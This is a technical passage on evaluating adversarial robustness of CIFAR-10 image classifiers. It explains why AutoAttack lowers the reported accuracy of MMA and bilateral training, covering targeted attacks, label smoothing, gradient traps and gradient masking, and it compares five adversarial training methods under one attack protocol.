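Scores under each of AutoAttack's component attacks help explain each drop. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while the targeted version tries nine wrong classes in turn.

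| Model | Cross-entropy, untargeted | Ratio loss, untargeted | Ratio loss, targeted | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 46.03% | 44.28% | 53.10% |
| MMA, cap 32/255 | 50.12% | 50.26% | 41.74% | 55.53% |
| Bilateral, model A | 59.09% | 40.33% | 33.61% | 64.22% |
| Bilateral, model B | 69.62% | 36.58% | 29.73% | 66.77% |

The three gradient attacks agree to within two points on the Mądry model. On the MMA model, changing the loss makes no difference, but targeting particular wrong classes lowers the score by more than eight points. More steps or a better step size would not have revealed this drop, since Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss gives almost the same score as the direct PGD attack of Ding and colleagues (50.12% against 50.20%).

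A likely cause is that the training attack resembled the one used for testing. MMA training looks for boundary points with untargeted PGD, so it would miss closer errors in directions that this attack seldom takes, and an untargeted evaluation would miss them too. The problem did not appear for the l2 version at a budget of 0.5, where AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy only from 66.18% to 66.09%.

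The choice of loss accounts for much of the drop for the bilateral models. Their softened training labels are ordinary label smoothing when the wrong classes share the remaining probability evenly. With ten classes, a rule that keeps the correct class nine times as likely as any other can lower the correct class's probability to 0.5 and give each of the others about 0.056. A model trained on such labels tends to give the wrong classes similar probabilities. The cross-entropy gradient weights each wrong class by its probability, so the attack pushes all nine up together instead of raising one above the correct class.

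An attack can get stuck where the loss is high but the prediction is still correct, which Xia, Li and colleagues (2021) call a gradient trap in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They examined the ten failed attacks that had raised the loss most on an adversarially trained network, and found the probability spread over several classes with none dominant. With three classes, for example, an attack might lower the correct class to 0.40 and leave the others at 0.30 each, giving a loss of −ln 0.40 = 0.92 and a correct prediction. If the correct class were instead at 0.45 and the others at 0.54 and 0.01, the prediction would be wrong but the loss would be only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy therefore selects the first perturbation, even though it fails.

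Gradient masking probably adds to the effect, since Wang and Zhang aimed for small gradients, which can cause it. On model B, Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, found more errors than Auto-PGD did on the cross-entropy loss.

Customized Adversarial Training also softens its labels, so the same weakness of cross-entropy attacks may explain part of its drop. Ye and colleagues blame mild training examples, which would also make the model truly fragile.

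When a full AutoAttack run takes too much compute, targeted Auto-PGD on the ratio loss is the safest single substitute. Across the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested, model accuracy under this attack was never more than 12 points higher than under the best attack. With Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, the gap reached 89 points. MNIST is an exception, because Square Attack was usually the strongest of AutoAttack's component attacks there.

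AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020) is not always enough. Since September 2021, its code has included automatic checks that warn when the standard version may be unsuitable. Croce and colleagues also raise the risk that new defences may adapt to AutoAttack. For a per-example method, a sensible extra attack would target the classes and directions that the method's budget search tends to miss.

### Five methods under one protocol

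Xia and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with each of five methods and attacked all five models the same way. They chose an l-infinity budget of 0.024 (about 6.1/255) because it cut an undefended model's accuracy below 1%. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every combination of 22 losses and five sources of perturbations (the model itself and four others).

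| Method | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | All l-infinity attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 81.8% | 62.3% | 56.5% |
| TRADES | 87.5% | 62.2% | 56.4% |
| Bilateral | 82.2% | 61.7% | 55.8% |
| Instance-adaptive | 87.1% | 63.0% | 57.8% |
| Customized | 88.4% | 62.7% | 56.4% |

Instance-adaptive training has the highest robust accuracy here under the full set of attacks. It beats ordinary adversarial training by 1.3 points on robust accuracy and 5.3 points on clean accuracy. TRADES, which uses one budget for every image, has slightly higher clean accuracy than instance-adaptive training and 1.4 points less robust accuracy. Xia and colleagues took each method's settings from its original paper, did not train models at a series of constant budgets, and do not mention repeated runs. We therefore cannot tell from the table whether adaptive budgets improve on the best trade-off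 between clean and robust accuracy that constant budgets can reach.

Some details also suggest that the attacks were weak or the reimplementations unfaithful. Xia and colleagues' PGD formula sets the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps, so a pixel reaches the edge of its budget only if every step moves it in the same direction. Their bilateral model has ten points less clean accuracy than Wang and Zhang's own models and twice the robustness, so it can hardly be the same kind of model. Customized Adversarial Training has 56.4% accuracy under attack in their results but had 16.76% under AutoAttack when Ye and colleagues re-ran it, a gap too wide for the smaller budget alone to explain.

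The same experiment shows how an average over different kinds of attack can mislead. Xia and colleagues added attacks under the l1 norm (the sum of all the changes) and the l2 norm, and attacks that shift pixels instead of recolouring them. Customized Adversarial Training had the highest average accuracy of the five over all 660 attacks, 72.4%, but the lowest share of images classified correctly under every attack, 0.3%, compared with 0.9% for ordinary adversarial training.
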